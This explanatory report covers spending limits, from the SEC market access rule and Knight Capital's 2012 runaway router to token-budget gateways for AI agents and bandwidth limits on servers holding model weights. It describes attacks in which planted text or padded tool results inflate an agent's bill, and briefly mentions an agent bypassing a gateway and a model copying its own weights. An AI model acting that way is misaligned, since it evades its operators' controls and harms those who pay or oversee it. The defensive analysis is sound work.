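Only broker-dealers, firms registered to trade securities for customers or for themselves, can be members of a US stock exchange. Each broker-dealer is legally responsible for every order sent under its identification code. By 2010 many of them let fast-trading customers use that code to send orders straight to the exchange, sometimes with no checks, which traders called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, decided to end naked access. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that the practice made up 38% of daily US share trading.

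The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. This calculation multiplies rate by detection time, as the harm bound for the shop's refunds does, but the result is the value of the orders, not the money lost.

Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires automated checks before an order reaches the exchange. Two of them concern money:

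- The broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its system rejects any order that would exceed them.
- The system rejects orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is out of range or because they repeat earlier orders.

A broker needs both a credit threshold and a check that compares an order's price with the current price. In one of the SEC's examples, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types in 2 shares at $2,000. Each order totals $4,000, so only the price check would catch the error.

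The thresholds apply to orders entered, whether or not they have led to a trade. One firm had asked to count only completed trades, which would have blocked further orders only after the customer was over the limit. The SEC replied that exposure builds up too quickly for that. The SEC's method resembles reservation, since an order uses part of the limit as soon as the customer sends it.

The SEC allowed a discount for strategies in which few orders lead to trades, but this weakens the guarantee. If a broker assumes that one order in ten will trade, a $1 million threshold lets through $10 million of orders. If they all trade, the customer ends up at ten times the threshold. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking the accuracy of their models, but a model based on normal trading may be least accurate when a program malfunctions.

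A customer who trades on several exchanges could use the full limit on each one, as the shop's agents did with separate buckets. A broker may therefore split a $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it can't then raise the limit on one exchange when another's is unused. Khan's sub-agents faced the same trade-off when they divided a budget in advance.

### Why customers may not hold their own limits

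The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Its staff must be able to watch the controls in real time, and only they may decide to change a threshold, for instance to adjust a customer's credit during the day. An independent company may build, house and maintain the software, and may change a setting on the broker's specific instruction, but the customer may not do any of these things.

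Some firms objected that customers' technology could be just as good. One proposed that a broker buy a customer's system, disable the customer's control over it and use it to monitor that customer. The SEC accepted that some customers had effective technology but still required brokers to use software developed independently of their customers. A customer in charge of its own limits would be "policing itself", while the broker would carry the immediate financial risk and the legal responsibility. A broker that fails to control that risk endangers itself and possibly the wider market. Ethereum senders can safely choose their own gas limits partly because they pay for the gas, but a trading customer's losses can fall on others.

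Customers may still add tighter limits of their own. The broker can delegate certain legal checks, such as watching for fraud, to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer and knows the final investor better. The broker remains responsible for the result and can't assume the checks exist just because the customer says they do. It may not delegate the credit and capital thresholds.

The SEC imposed this by law partly because of competition. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the danger, and the SEC feared they would lose business until they offered it too.

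The rule also covers a broker's trading for itself, where the broker sets its own capital threshold. In that case, the broker's "exclusive control" of the limit doesn't separate the limit from the people or programs that trade. The firm has to separate them internally, which Knight had not done.

### How one server sent millions of orders

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a feature called Power Peg in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

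In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a marker on orders that had once switched on an old feature called Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server the marker still switched on Power Peg.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

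Before the opening, Knight had also received 212 customer orders meant for the opening auction. The eighth server handled these orders and kept sending new ones to the exchanges for each of them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order and 1,500 a second. (The SEC's press release, reprinted in UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, mentions more than 4 million orders, but the SEC's formal order gives that figure for completed trades.)

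Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

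Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders arriving at those servers then started Power Peg as well, which made the fault worse before anyone stopped it.

### The limits Knight already had

Knight had several controls that might appear to cover such an accident.

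| Control | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Orders before they reached the router | The router created the faulty orders afterwards |
| Price cap | Prices more than 9.5% worse than the best on the market | It didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 |
| Limits for some trading groups | Positions those groups held | They ignored orders still waiting to trade, and no firm-wide threshold could block orders |
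| $2 million limit on the "33 Account" | The account that collected the unmatched shares | Nothing linked it to the sending of orders |
| PMON, a monitoring program | Positions after each trade | It relied on people to act |

Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But PMON didn't display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. PMON also sent no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading its numbers were late and inaccurate. The account held shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new shares came from.

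PMON monitored trading but could not stop it. A faster, more accurate version would have helped staff react sooner, but the router would still have sent orders until someone stopped it. Knight had a stronger control for certain strategies of one trading group. Its systems automatically shut down trading when those strategies exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

The checks on incoming orders had a different weakness. The 212 orders passed them because the fault was in the router, which handled the orders after the checks. The SEC suggests a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the control could stop the router from buying more than 500 for that customer. It wouldn't need any information about Power Peg. An online shop could apply the same idea by placing its check between the agent's software and the payment service,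 so that a fault in the software can't add refunds after the check.

Knight had missed these problems in its reviews. The first review mainly listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover a possible router malfunction or the fact that PMON couldn't block orders. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't check whether others could also send erroneous orders.

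Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What an automatic halt would have saved

The figures below are arithmetic from the SEC's totals and don't appear in its order. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. The two sets of positions add up to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $148 million a minute. If the growth was steady and the loss was proportional to the positions, an automatic halt would have had these effects:

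| Halt when positions reach | Time until the halt | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.14 million | About $460 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million | $453 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million | $391 million |

Neither assumption is exactly right. Knight's own trades moved prices, so a smaller position would probably have lost proportionally less, and orders already on their way could have taken the total past the threshold. The comparison is still useful because the differences are so large. If a person had disconnected the router five minutes after the market opened, the loss would have been about $51 million, far less than Knight actually lost but much more than it would have lost with an automatic halt at the $100 million threshold.

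Because the fault was so fast, connecting the limit to the orders mattered far more than choosing the right number. A halt at $2 million might have been too sensitive, since the router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and stopping it over a small mismatch would have delayed many legitimate orders. But a threshold 50 times higher would have saved almost as much.

### Throttles and the kill function in EU rules

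The US rule asks for controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves much of their form to the broker. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of each order, much as US brokers do. The regulation adds controls on activity:

- Message limits stop a firm from sending an exchange too many instructions to place, change or cancel orders.
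- Automatic throttles count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- A kill function lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded.

The throttle is an action cap, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault. At Knight's average pace, a cap of 10,000 trades would have stopped the router after about seven seconds. But the result depends on what the firm counts. If it had counted each customer's order as one use of the strategy, the total would have reached only 212, and the same cap would not have stopped the router.

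The kill function depends on a person, and it can't reverse completed trades. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have helped only if someone had also stopped the router from sending more. The US rule imposes a similar requirement less directly, since the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally.

The two systems largely agree on customers' access to exchanges. In guidance titled *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects a firm that gives clients direct access to apply its own controls, separate from the clients' controls. Only that firm may set or change the limits. A trading firm also can't rely solely on the exchange's checks.

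### The 2026 guidance on overrides and AI

ESMA published the non-binding briefing in February 2026, after a review prompted by a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had built checks into their trading, but their practices varied and were not always robust.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block warns a trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader can override it, preferably by entering the details again. A hard block rejects the order, and ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it.

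ESMA also says that traders should not get around a hard block by splitting a refused order into smaller ones, and may not override it just because someone else agrees. The firm must first review the limit thoroughly, and any change should involve its risk and compliance staff. This separates traders from the staff who oversee the limits, a matter that the US requirement of exclusive control does not settle.

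ESMA's advice to write hard blocks into the trading algorithm itself, where possible, is less convincing. Traders presumably can't edit the code to change the blocks, but this placement offers less protection against a fault in the algorithm. Power Peg's counter was also part of the router's program, and Knight accidentally disabled it while rearranging the code. A second check outside the algorithm would still work after such a mistake.

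The briefing sets no separate order limits for AI. ESMA notes that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor the 2017 regulation specifically mentions AI, so a firm that uses it has to meet the same requirements as any other algorithmic trader. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

ESMA is concerned that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change in behaviour. It suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, change a risk threshold or change the logic of a kill switch. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

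### Delay, rejected orders and generous limits

Trading firms told the SEC that checking every order would slow trading and raise costs. The SEC conceded that the rule would probably cause delays, reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers, and restrict some smaller firms, but it judged the protection worth these drawbacks. It estimated that building or upgrading a system in-house would cost an average of $51,000 per broker, plus about $47,000 a year for maintenance. For 1,375 brokers, that comes to about $135 million in the first year, less than a third of what Knight lost in one morning.

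That comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. One firm expected to pay outside suppliers more than $1 million a year, and another more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. Its estimate also leaves out the trades that investors lose because of delays, which are harder to measure.

Checks will also reject some legitimate orders. A customer may deliberately send two identical orders, and a filter for duplicates can't distinguish these from a mistake. The SEC therefore let brokers adjust the filter to each customer's history and trading patterns. This reduces false alarms, but someone has to keep the settings up to date. A filter adjusted to a customer who often repeats orders will also be slower to detect a program stuck in a loop.

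Neither regulator sets a maximum for these limits, so a firm could choose one too high to ever affect its trading. The SEC expects brokers to base each customer's threshold on that customer's finances and trading, record their reasons and revise the figure when circumstances change. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference.

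ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, so that the people who profit from a high limit don't choose it alone. That is probably a better safeguard than a signature, but the firm still chooses the limit. A firm of Knight's size could have connected a $1 billion threshold to its router and defended it as suitable for its business. By the arithmetic above, it would still have lost about $69 million in under seven minutes.

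## Bounded Autonomy: a gateway that counts every call

Knight's router overspent by mistake, but someone can also make an AI agent overspend on purpose, because the agent reads text written by strangers and its owner pays for every token it reads. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to limit the damage. The gateway sets aside tokens before each call to a model, gives each part of a task its own budget, and keeps a small reserve for rescuing interrupted work.

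### Attacks that inflate an agent's bill

The attacker in this design controls something the agent reads, such as a document, a database record or the reply from a tool. Chen and colleagues consider three ways to drive up the bill:

- A tool returns far more text than the task needs, and the model has to read it all.
- The attacker plants text that stays in the conversation, so the agent sends it to the model again with later requests.
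- A tool keeps reporting errors or time-outs, and the agent keeps retrying.

Long tool results are expensive because agents usually resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a tool returns 30,000 tokens of padding after the second of 20 calls. The agent then sends the padding to the model 18 times, which adds 540,000 tokens to the bill. If the opening request has a tokens and every call brings back another t tokens, n calls use

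n × a + t × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Persistent Billable State*. The second term grows with the square of n. Some providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the cost but doesn't change the pattern.

The owner may not notice, because the agent can still finish its task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658 while the agents still gave mostly correct answers. In that worst case, the average output rose from 87 tokens to about 57,000.

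A spending cap alone doesn't defeat such an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cap spares the owner a huge bill, but the attacker can still use up the budget before the agent has done its work. A good defence has to limit total spending and also keep the agent working on its task.

### What the gateway takes for granted

The operator runs a program called the host, which manages each task and keeps the records. Every call to a model or a tool has to go through the gateway, the part of the host that enforces the limits. The agent has no credentials of its own, so it can't get the same work done by another route, which is what the Codex session did. Neither the agent nor the attacker can change the ledger, the budgets or the rules for deciding when work is complete.

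Chen and colleagues assume all this and do not test it. Their guarantee doesn't cover a compromised host, a route around the gateway, a provider that miscounts tokens, or actions whose effects the host can't observe. An operator who adopts the design still has to secure the host separately. Khan recommends a provider's cap as an outer limit, in addition to the limits on individual agents. Such a cap would still restrict the bill if the gateway failed.

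### One call, from reservation to release

Suppose the agent wants to send the model 12,000 tokens. The longest answer allowed is 16,000, roughly the limit in the tests with one of the two models. The call goes through four stages:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway counts the complete request, including the standing instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history. It adds the longest possible answer and sets aside 28,000 tokens. If the budget can't cover that, it refuses the call. (The design allows a small extra margin for counting errors, which this example ignores.)
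2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is about to send the call, then sends it. If the connection fails, the record shows that the provider may already have charged for the call. The 28,000 tokens stay reserved until the host establishes what happened, and the gateway doesn't simply send the call again.
3. **Settle.** The model answers with 1,500 tokens. The gateway records 13,500 tokens as spent and returns the other 14,500 to the budget.
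4. **Verify and release.** The host checks the result and any side effects before the agent sees it. If something is wrong, the gateway withholds the result, but the 13,500 tokens remain spent.

The last stage goes beyond the reservation schemes in most agent software. The gateway can break a loop between calls by withholding the result that would prompt the agent's next call. It looks for identical calls, repeated errors and stretches without progress, using fixed thresholds rather than another AI model.

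A tool call that involves no model uses no tokens, so a token budget alone would let an agent run such tools without limit. In the tests, the gateway also limited each task to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call to two minutes. If a tool's output goes into a later request to the model, the gateway counts it as input tokens.

### Why the total cannot pass the cap

Let H be the most tokens the whole task may use. The ledger divides H into five parts:

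H = S + P + A + U + R

S is the number of tokens the task has spent, and P is the number the gateway has reserved for calls that are in progress or unresolved. A is the unspent tokens in the accounts of individual subtasks, U is the tokens not yet given to any subtask, and R is what remains in the recovery fund. The table follows the call above through a task with a cap of 600,000 tokens and a subtask budget of 63,750 (derived below). The cap is an illustration, because the paper doesn't publish the values of H it used.

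| After this step | Spent (S) | Reserved (P) | Subtask (A) | Unallocated (U) | Recovery (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 540,000 | 60,000 |
| The subtask gets its budget | 0 | 0 | 63,750 | 476,250 | 60,000 |
| The gateway reserves for the call | 0 | 28,000 | 35,750 | 476,250 | 60,000 |
| The gateway settles the call | 13,500 | 0 | 50,250 | 476,250 | 60,000 |

Every row adds up to 600,000 because each step only moves tokens from one column to another. The gateway rejects any move that would make a column negative. Since the other four columns can't fall below zero, S can't exceed H, however many calls the agent makes and whatever the attacker writes. The gateway also makes each reservation in one indivisible step, which prevents the overspending that Khan found when several sub-agents read the same balance.

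The guarantee fails if a call uses more tokens than the gateway reserved, which can happen when a provider's output limit doesn't count hidden reasoning tokens. The gateway then records a breach and stops the task.

### A budget for each subtask, granted once

Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed map of the task. For the online shop, handling a complaint about a missing parcel might have three subtasks: find the order, check the carrier's record and issue the refund. The map lists the tools each subtask may use, the order in which subtasks can start and a test for whether each is complete. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change the map.

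The host checks the business's own records to decide whether a subtask is complete. If the agent claims to have issued a refund, the host looks for the refund. Once the subtask is complete, the host unlocks the next one and replaces the old conversation with a short note of the facts still needed. Replacing the conversation also removes any padding an attacker has planted.

Zhang and colleagues found that summarising earlier tool results worked better than deleting them on tasks that needed those results. Deletion led to 2 successes out of 12 with each of two providers, while short factual summaries led to 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping all the raw results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them.

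The size of a subtask's budget comes from runs without attacks. Consider a normal subtask with three calls, each of which may produce up to 16,000 tokens:

| Call | Input | Actual use | Spent before the call | Spent before, plus reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 13,500 | 0 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 13,500 | 44,500 |
| 3 | 17,000 | 18,000 | 29,500 | 62,500 |

The subtask uses only 47,500 tokens, but it needs a budget of 62,500 or the gateway will refuse the third call. Chen and colleagues therefore record whichever is larger, total use or peak need. For each training task they keep the figure from its most demanding subtask, then choose a value that covers 95% of the tasks. They adjust that value based on how far it would have missed on training tasks held out from the calculation.

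The result is one reference figure for each model and type of work. When a subtask starts, the host takes the larger of this figure and the reservation for the first call, then adds 2%. A reference figure of 62,500 gives the 63,750 tokens in the ledger. A simple lookup gets the same reference figure as the most demanding subtask, so an attacker can waste far more tokens on the lookup than it normally needs.

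The published rule for the adjustment is hard to reconcile with the study's data. Under the rule, a training task the agent fails counts as needing infinitely many tokens. Banking has 58 training tasks and the adjustment is the 57th lowest score, so two failures would leave no usable budget. Yet the agents succeeded on only about half of the banking test tasks. The rule also needs at least 19 training tasks, and a small practice domain had three. The researchers may have repeated failed runs or set some budgets another way, but they don't explain this.

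The host grants each subtask's budget only once, whatever the amount. It records the grant under the subtask's place on the map, so the agent can't get another by retrying, restarting, making a new plan or changing its name. If the unallocated money can't cover the full grant, the host refuses it and suspends ordinary work, because an agent with a smaller budget might spend it all and then fail.

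### A recovery fund that cannot be refilled

Stopping a subtask for good would waste the work before it, but giving it a fresh budget would reward the attacker for interrupting it. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of H at the start as a recovery fund for the whole task, which can make at most three recovery attempts. Successful attempts count toward this limit. Restarting the task doesn't refill the fund, and the ordinary budget can't add to it.

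Recovery can begin when a subtask runs out of money, when the gateway detects a loop or when a tool has a temporary fault. The host first stops ordinary work and settles any outstanding costs. It then checks what the interrupted actions did. If the shop's agent requested a refund just before the interruption, the host looks for it in the payment records. A completed refund stands, and the agent may retry only if the refund never happened. If the host can't find out, it forbids a retry because the customer might be paid twice.

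The agent restarts from verified facts, without the results the gateway withheld. It still has to reserve tokens for each call. With a cap of 600,000 tokens, the fund holds 60,000. If every recovery call is like the one above, the balance falls to 46,500, then 33,000, then 19,500. The gateway refuses a fourth call because it would need to reserve 28,000. A fund that seems large as a share of the total may therefore cover only a few calls, especially if the model can give long answers.

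### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. Most involved airlines, shops, telecoms or banking. The benchmark's distinctive feature is that the agent and the simulated customer can both use tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a step (Barres and Dong, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). The comparison agent had the same task map, tools, step limit and deadline, but no token budgets, gateway controls or recovery fund.

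Without an attack, the full design completed about as many tasks as the comparison agent. Both succeeded on 76% of tasks with Qwen. With DeepSeek, the full design succeeded on 86% and the comparison agent on 83%, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be chance. Total token use changed by less than 2% with either model, although telecom tasks used 9% more with Qwen and 5% more with DeepSeek.

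The next table shows the heaviest version of each attack with Qwen. A kibibyte (KiB) is 1,024 bytes, or roughly a thousand characters of English text.

| Attack | Tokens, comparison agent | Tokens, with the gateway | Change | Success, comparison agent | Success, with the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool output padded with 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | Not stated | 3 points lower |
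| Up to four planted messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Four false time-outs | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The gateway was most useful against oversized tool outputs. As the padding in these outputs grew from 64 to 512 KiB, the comparison agent's token use more than tripled, while the gateway kept its agent between about 201,000 and 219,000 tokens. With DeepSeek, the gateway reduced token use by a similar proportion, about 74% at the largest size, but the success rate was noticeably lower.

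Under the heaviest context attack, the gateway saved about 62,000 tokens per task, but success fell by 14 percentage points. At the three lighter settings, it succeeded as often as the comparison agent or slightly more often. An owner who loses a sale with every failed conversation might prefer to pay for the extra tokens.

This attack may also have tested persistence less severely than intended. Up to four planted messages increased the comparison agent's token use by about 95,000, while a single padded tool output of 64 KiB, an eighth as much text, increased it by about 106,000. Perhaps the planted messages dropped out of the conversation quickly, or the agents stopped sooner.

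The gateway could prevent little extra use in the error attack, because four false time-outs raised the comparison agent's use by only about a fifth. An attacker who caused a real endless loop would not stop at four time-outs. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls is closer to what owners worry about, though in this test the step limit that both agents shared would have ended such a run.

### How much the recovery fund contributed

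The researchers repeated the attacks on Qwen without the recovery fund to measure the fund's effect. The figures combine all strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Interrupted subtasks later completed | Share of the fund used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted messages | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized outputs | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False time-outs | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

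Without recovery, the gateway would have been a poor defence for anyone who needed the work done, because the attacker could no longer run up the bill but could stop most of the tasks. The agent behind the gateway completed 21% of tasks under planted messages, while the undefended agent completed 57% even under the heaviest version of that attack.

Recovery more than doubled success against the first two attacks and used at most 39% of a fund equal to 10% of the cap. It probably worked partly because the agent restarts without the harmful text, whereas extra money alone would have left it reading the same padding. False time-outs are harder to recover from because the tool may fail again after the restart.

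### What the comparison leaves open

The study doesn't show whether the whole design is necessary. The comparison agent had no token limit and used 912,800 tokens, so almost any working cap would have reduced its use. The study didn't include an agent whose only control was the same H, enforced by reservation. That control would probably have limited total token use just as reliably, but it's unclear how many tasks the agent would have completed.

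It is also unclear which part of the design saved the tokens. The gateway can limit the size of a tool result as well as count it, and the notes between subtasks remove padding that the gateway let through. Either could account for much of the 76.9% saving, even without a calibrated budget. The recovery fund is the only part the researchers removed on its own, so the tests give good evidence for the fund and much less for the calibration.

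The design also requires someone to map every task in advance and write a test for its completion. This is realistic for refunds and flight changes, which follow set procedures and leave a record. It is much harder for research or open-ended programming, where the agent discovers the subtasks as it works. The study doesn't show how much work the map takes to write, or how much it helps, since the comparison agent had it too.

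Finally, the cap covers only tokens. A stranger who persuades the shop's agent to approve a false claim may use very few tokens. The map restricts which tools the agent can use, but the shop still needs a separate limit on refunds.

### What hard stops cost in finished work

Bounded Autonomy did not test a plain cap. Other experiments help fill that gap, though they used different tasks. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 136 faulty programs to repair, four times each. With only a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, the agent solved 73.5%. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, it solved 53.5%, and tokens per solved problem fell from 13,720 to 1,179.

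The cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the cost per success by a factor of almost twelve. A quarter of the uncapped runs hit the hidden limit, and those runs probably account for most of the spending. A somewhat higher cap might have saved most of the money and lost fewer repairs. Telling the agent about the cap didn't help. It solved 57.9% when told the budget and 60.7% when given an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

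Zhang and colleagues tested a more flexible limit. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, an agent completed 13 of 24 long tasks. It completed 22 when the host could raise the cap to 13 or 16 cents after checking that the agent had reached agreed milestones. The average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. However, the experiment didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, so the improvement may come from the larger budget rather than the checks. The checks are still useful under attack, because a tool that returns only padding can't get the agent a higher cap.

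An agent may fail a task that can be done within its budget. *Aegis* (2025) confirmed that all its tasks could be solved within 20 turns and 20,000 tokens. Running out of turns or tokens still caused 45% of the failures in retail tasks and 83% in tasks using customer-management software. In some of the customer-management tasks, the agent fetched hundreds of records and then had to write them all out again for the next tool. A better tool might prevent such failures with fewer tokens than a larger budget would require.

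Sometimes a stop barely reduces an agent's performance. In *Agent in a Bottle*, removing the stop helped some agents, but the number of runs that fell clearly short of the underlying model's normal performance dropped only from 48 to 47 out of 60. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on a set of cybersecurity challenges.

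A hard stop reduces success only when it ends a run that would have succeeded. An operator can estimate how often this happens by letting a sample of stopped runs continue in a test environment and counting how many finish the task. If few do, raising the limit will mostly make failed runs longer. If many do, the limit is too low or the agent is using its budget badly.

### Agent libOS: charging every ancestor

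Bounded Autonomy gives each subtask on a fixed map a separate account. That arrangement suits an agent whose work is known in advance, but some agents write new tools and start other agents as they go. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for running them. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of *Persistent Billable State*.)

Agent libOS charges each use to the process responsible and to all its ancestors, much as Linux control groups apply every limit above a process. Suppose a main agent may use 100,000 tokens, its helper 60,000 and the helper's own helper 50,000. If the last one uses 20,000, the three balances fall to 80,000, 40,000 and 30,000. The main agent therefore can't gain tokens by starting more helpers. It also can't gain them by copying itself from a saved checkpoint, because the system reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's.

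Like Bounded Autonomy, Agent libOS reserves the most a model call may use before sending it. The two differ when a crash leaves the outcome unclear. The earlier call reserved 28,000 tokens and used 13,500. If Agent libOS can prove that the call was never sent, it returns the whole reservation. If the call may have been sent and no better measurement exists, it charges all 28,000, which settles the charge but can waste 14,500 tokens. Bounded Autonomy keeps the 28,000 pending until the actual usage is known, which may recover the unused tokens but can delay later work. Neither system lets the agent spend the disputed tokens again.

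The token counts in Agent libOS are not a reliable measure of the bill, because the system treats a request and its automatic retries as one logical call and a provider may charge for more than one of them. In one set of tests, 189 logical calls led to 195 attempts. An owner who wants to cap spending still needs a limit at the provider, or a gateway that reserves tokens for every attempt.

Zhang tested whether Agent libOS blocked forbidden actions and recovered correctly from crashes. In 33 scripted tasks, it allowed none of the unauthorised actions that the tests looked for, and it passed all six of the main crash tests. Zhang did not measure how budgets affect success or how the system handles attacks designed to waste tokens. Zhang acknowledges that hostile text can still use up an agent's budget or lead it to take a harmful action that its permissions allow. Agent libOS also runs as an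 ordinary program, so operator-authorised native code can act outside its checks. Zhang recommends running such code in a container or a small virtual machine for stronger isolation.

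## Bandwidth limits on computers that store model weights

An AI developer can make its model weights harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave the computers that store them.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model, once someone has the weights, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

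### Why size helps the defender

The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so their theft is easier to detect from the amount of data a company sends out than the theft of a password, which fits in a single message. The idea goes back at least to 2024, when RAND wrote that the models' size made theft "easier to monitor or prevent". *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the same year by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, worked it out in more detail. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, credits both, along with Anthropic, and explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever the method.

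The bandwidth limit applies whether the weights are being copied by a criminal with a stolen password, a dishonest employee or the model itself. According to the forum post *But have the weights left the server*, an AI agent usually runs its code on a different computer from the one that holds its weights. An agent that tried to copy its own weights would first have to break into the computer that holds them, and would then face the same limit.

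A bandwidth limit protects only large files. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, is small enough for an engineer to remember. A later RAND report adds that research insights can leak through conversations or a visible screen. The limit also does little against an intruder who uses the model without copying it, because the intruder needs to send out only the model's answers.

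### How much time a limit buys

If the weights take up W bytes and the network lets out at most r bytes a second, copying them all takes at least W/r seconds. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If a thief first compresses the data tenfold, copying it takes about 1.2 days. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, but a defender should allow for some compression.

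| Total outbound rate | One terabyte | One terabyte, compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 11.6 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 megabytes a second | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

The limit prevents nothing by itself. If nobody notices the theft for 12 days, the thief gets the whole terabyte while the limit works exactly as intended. It helps only if the time T needed to notice and stop the theft is shorter than the copying time. If the thief can compress the data by a factor c, the rate must satisfy

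r < W/(cT).

(With a token bucket, the burst counts too, so b + rT must be less than W/c.)

Suppose the security staff review outgoing traffic once a week and need a day to act, so T can be eight days. To protect one terabyte of weights that could be compressed tenfold, they must keep the limit below about 0.14 megabytes a second. If an automatic alarm and staff on call reduce T to two hours, the limit can be almost 14 megabytes a second, nearly a hundred times higher, with the same protection.

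An online shop's refund losses grow by up to $40 with each extra minute, but the loss from copied weights doesn't build up evenly. A model with half its weights missing is probably of little use, so stopping the copy on day six may save nearly everything of value, whereas stopping it on day 12 saves nothing.

### What Anthropic has announced

Anthropic announced bandwidth limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It applied these protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, many of which follow other organisations' established practice. Less common were the "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the model weights. The full report,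 *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes these controls as experimental.

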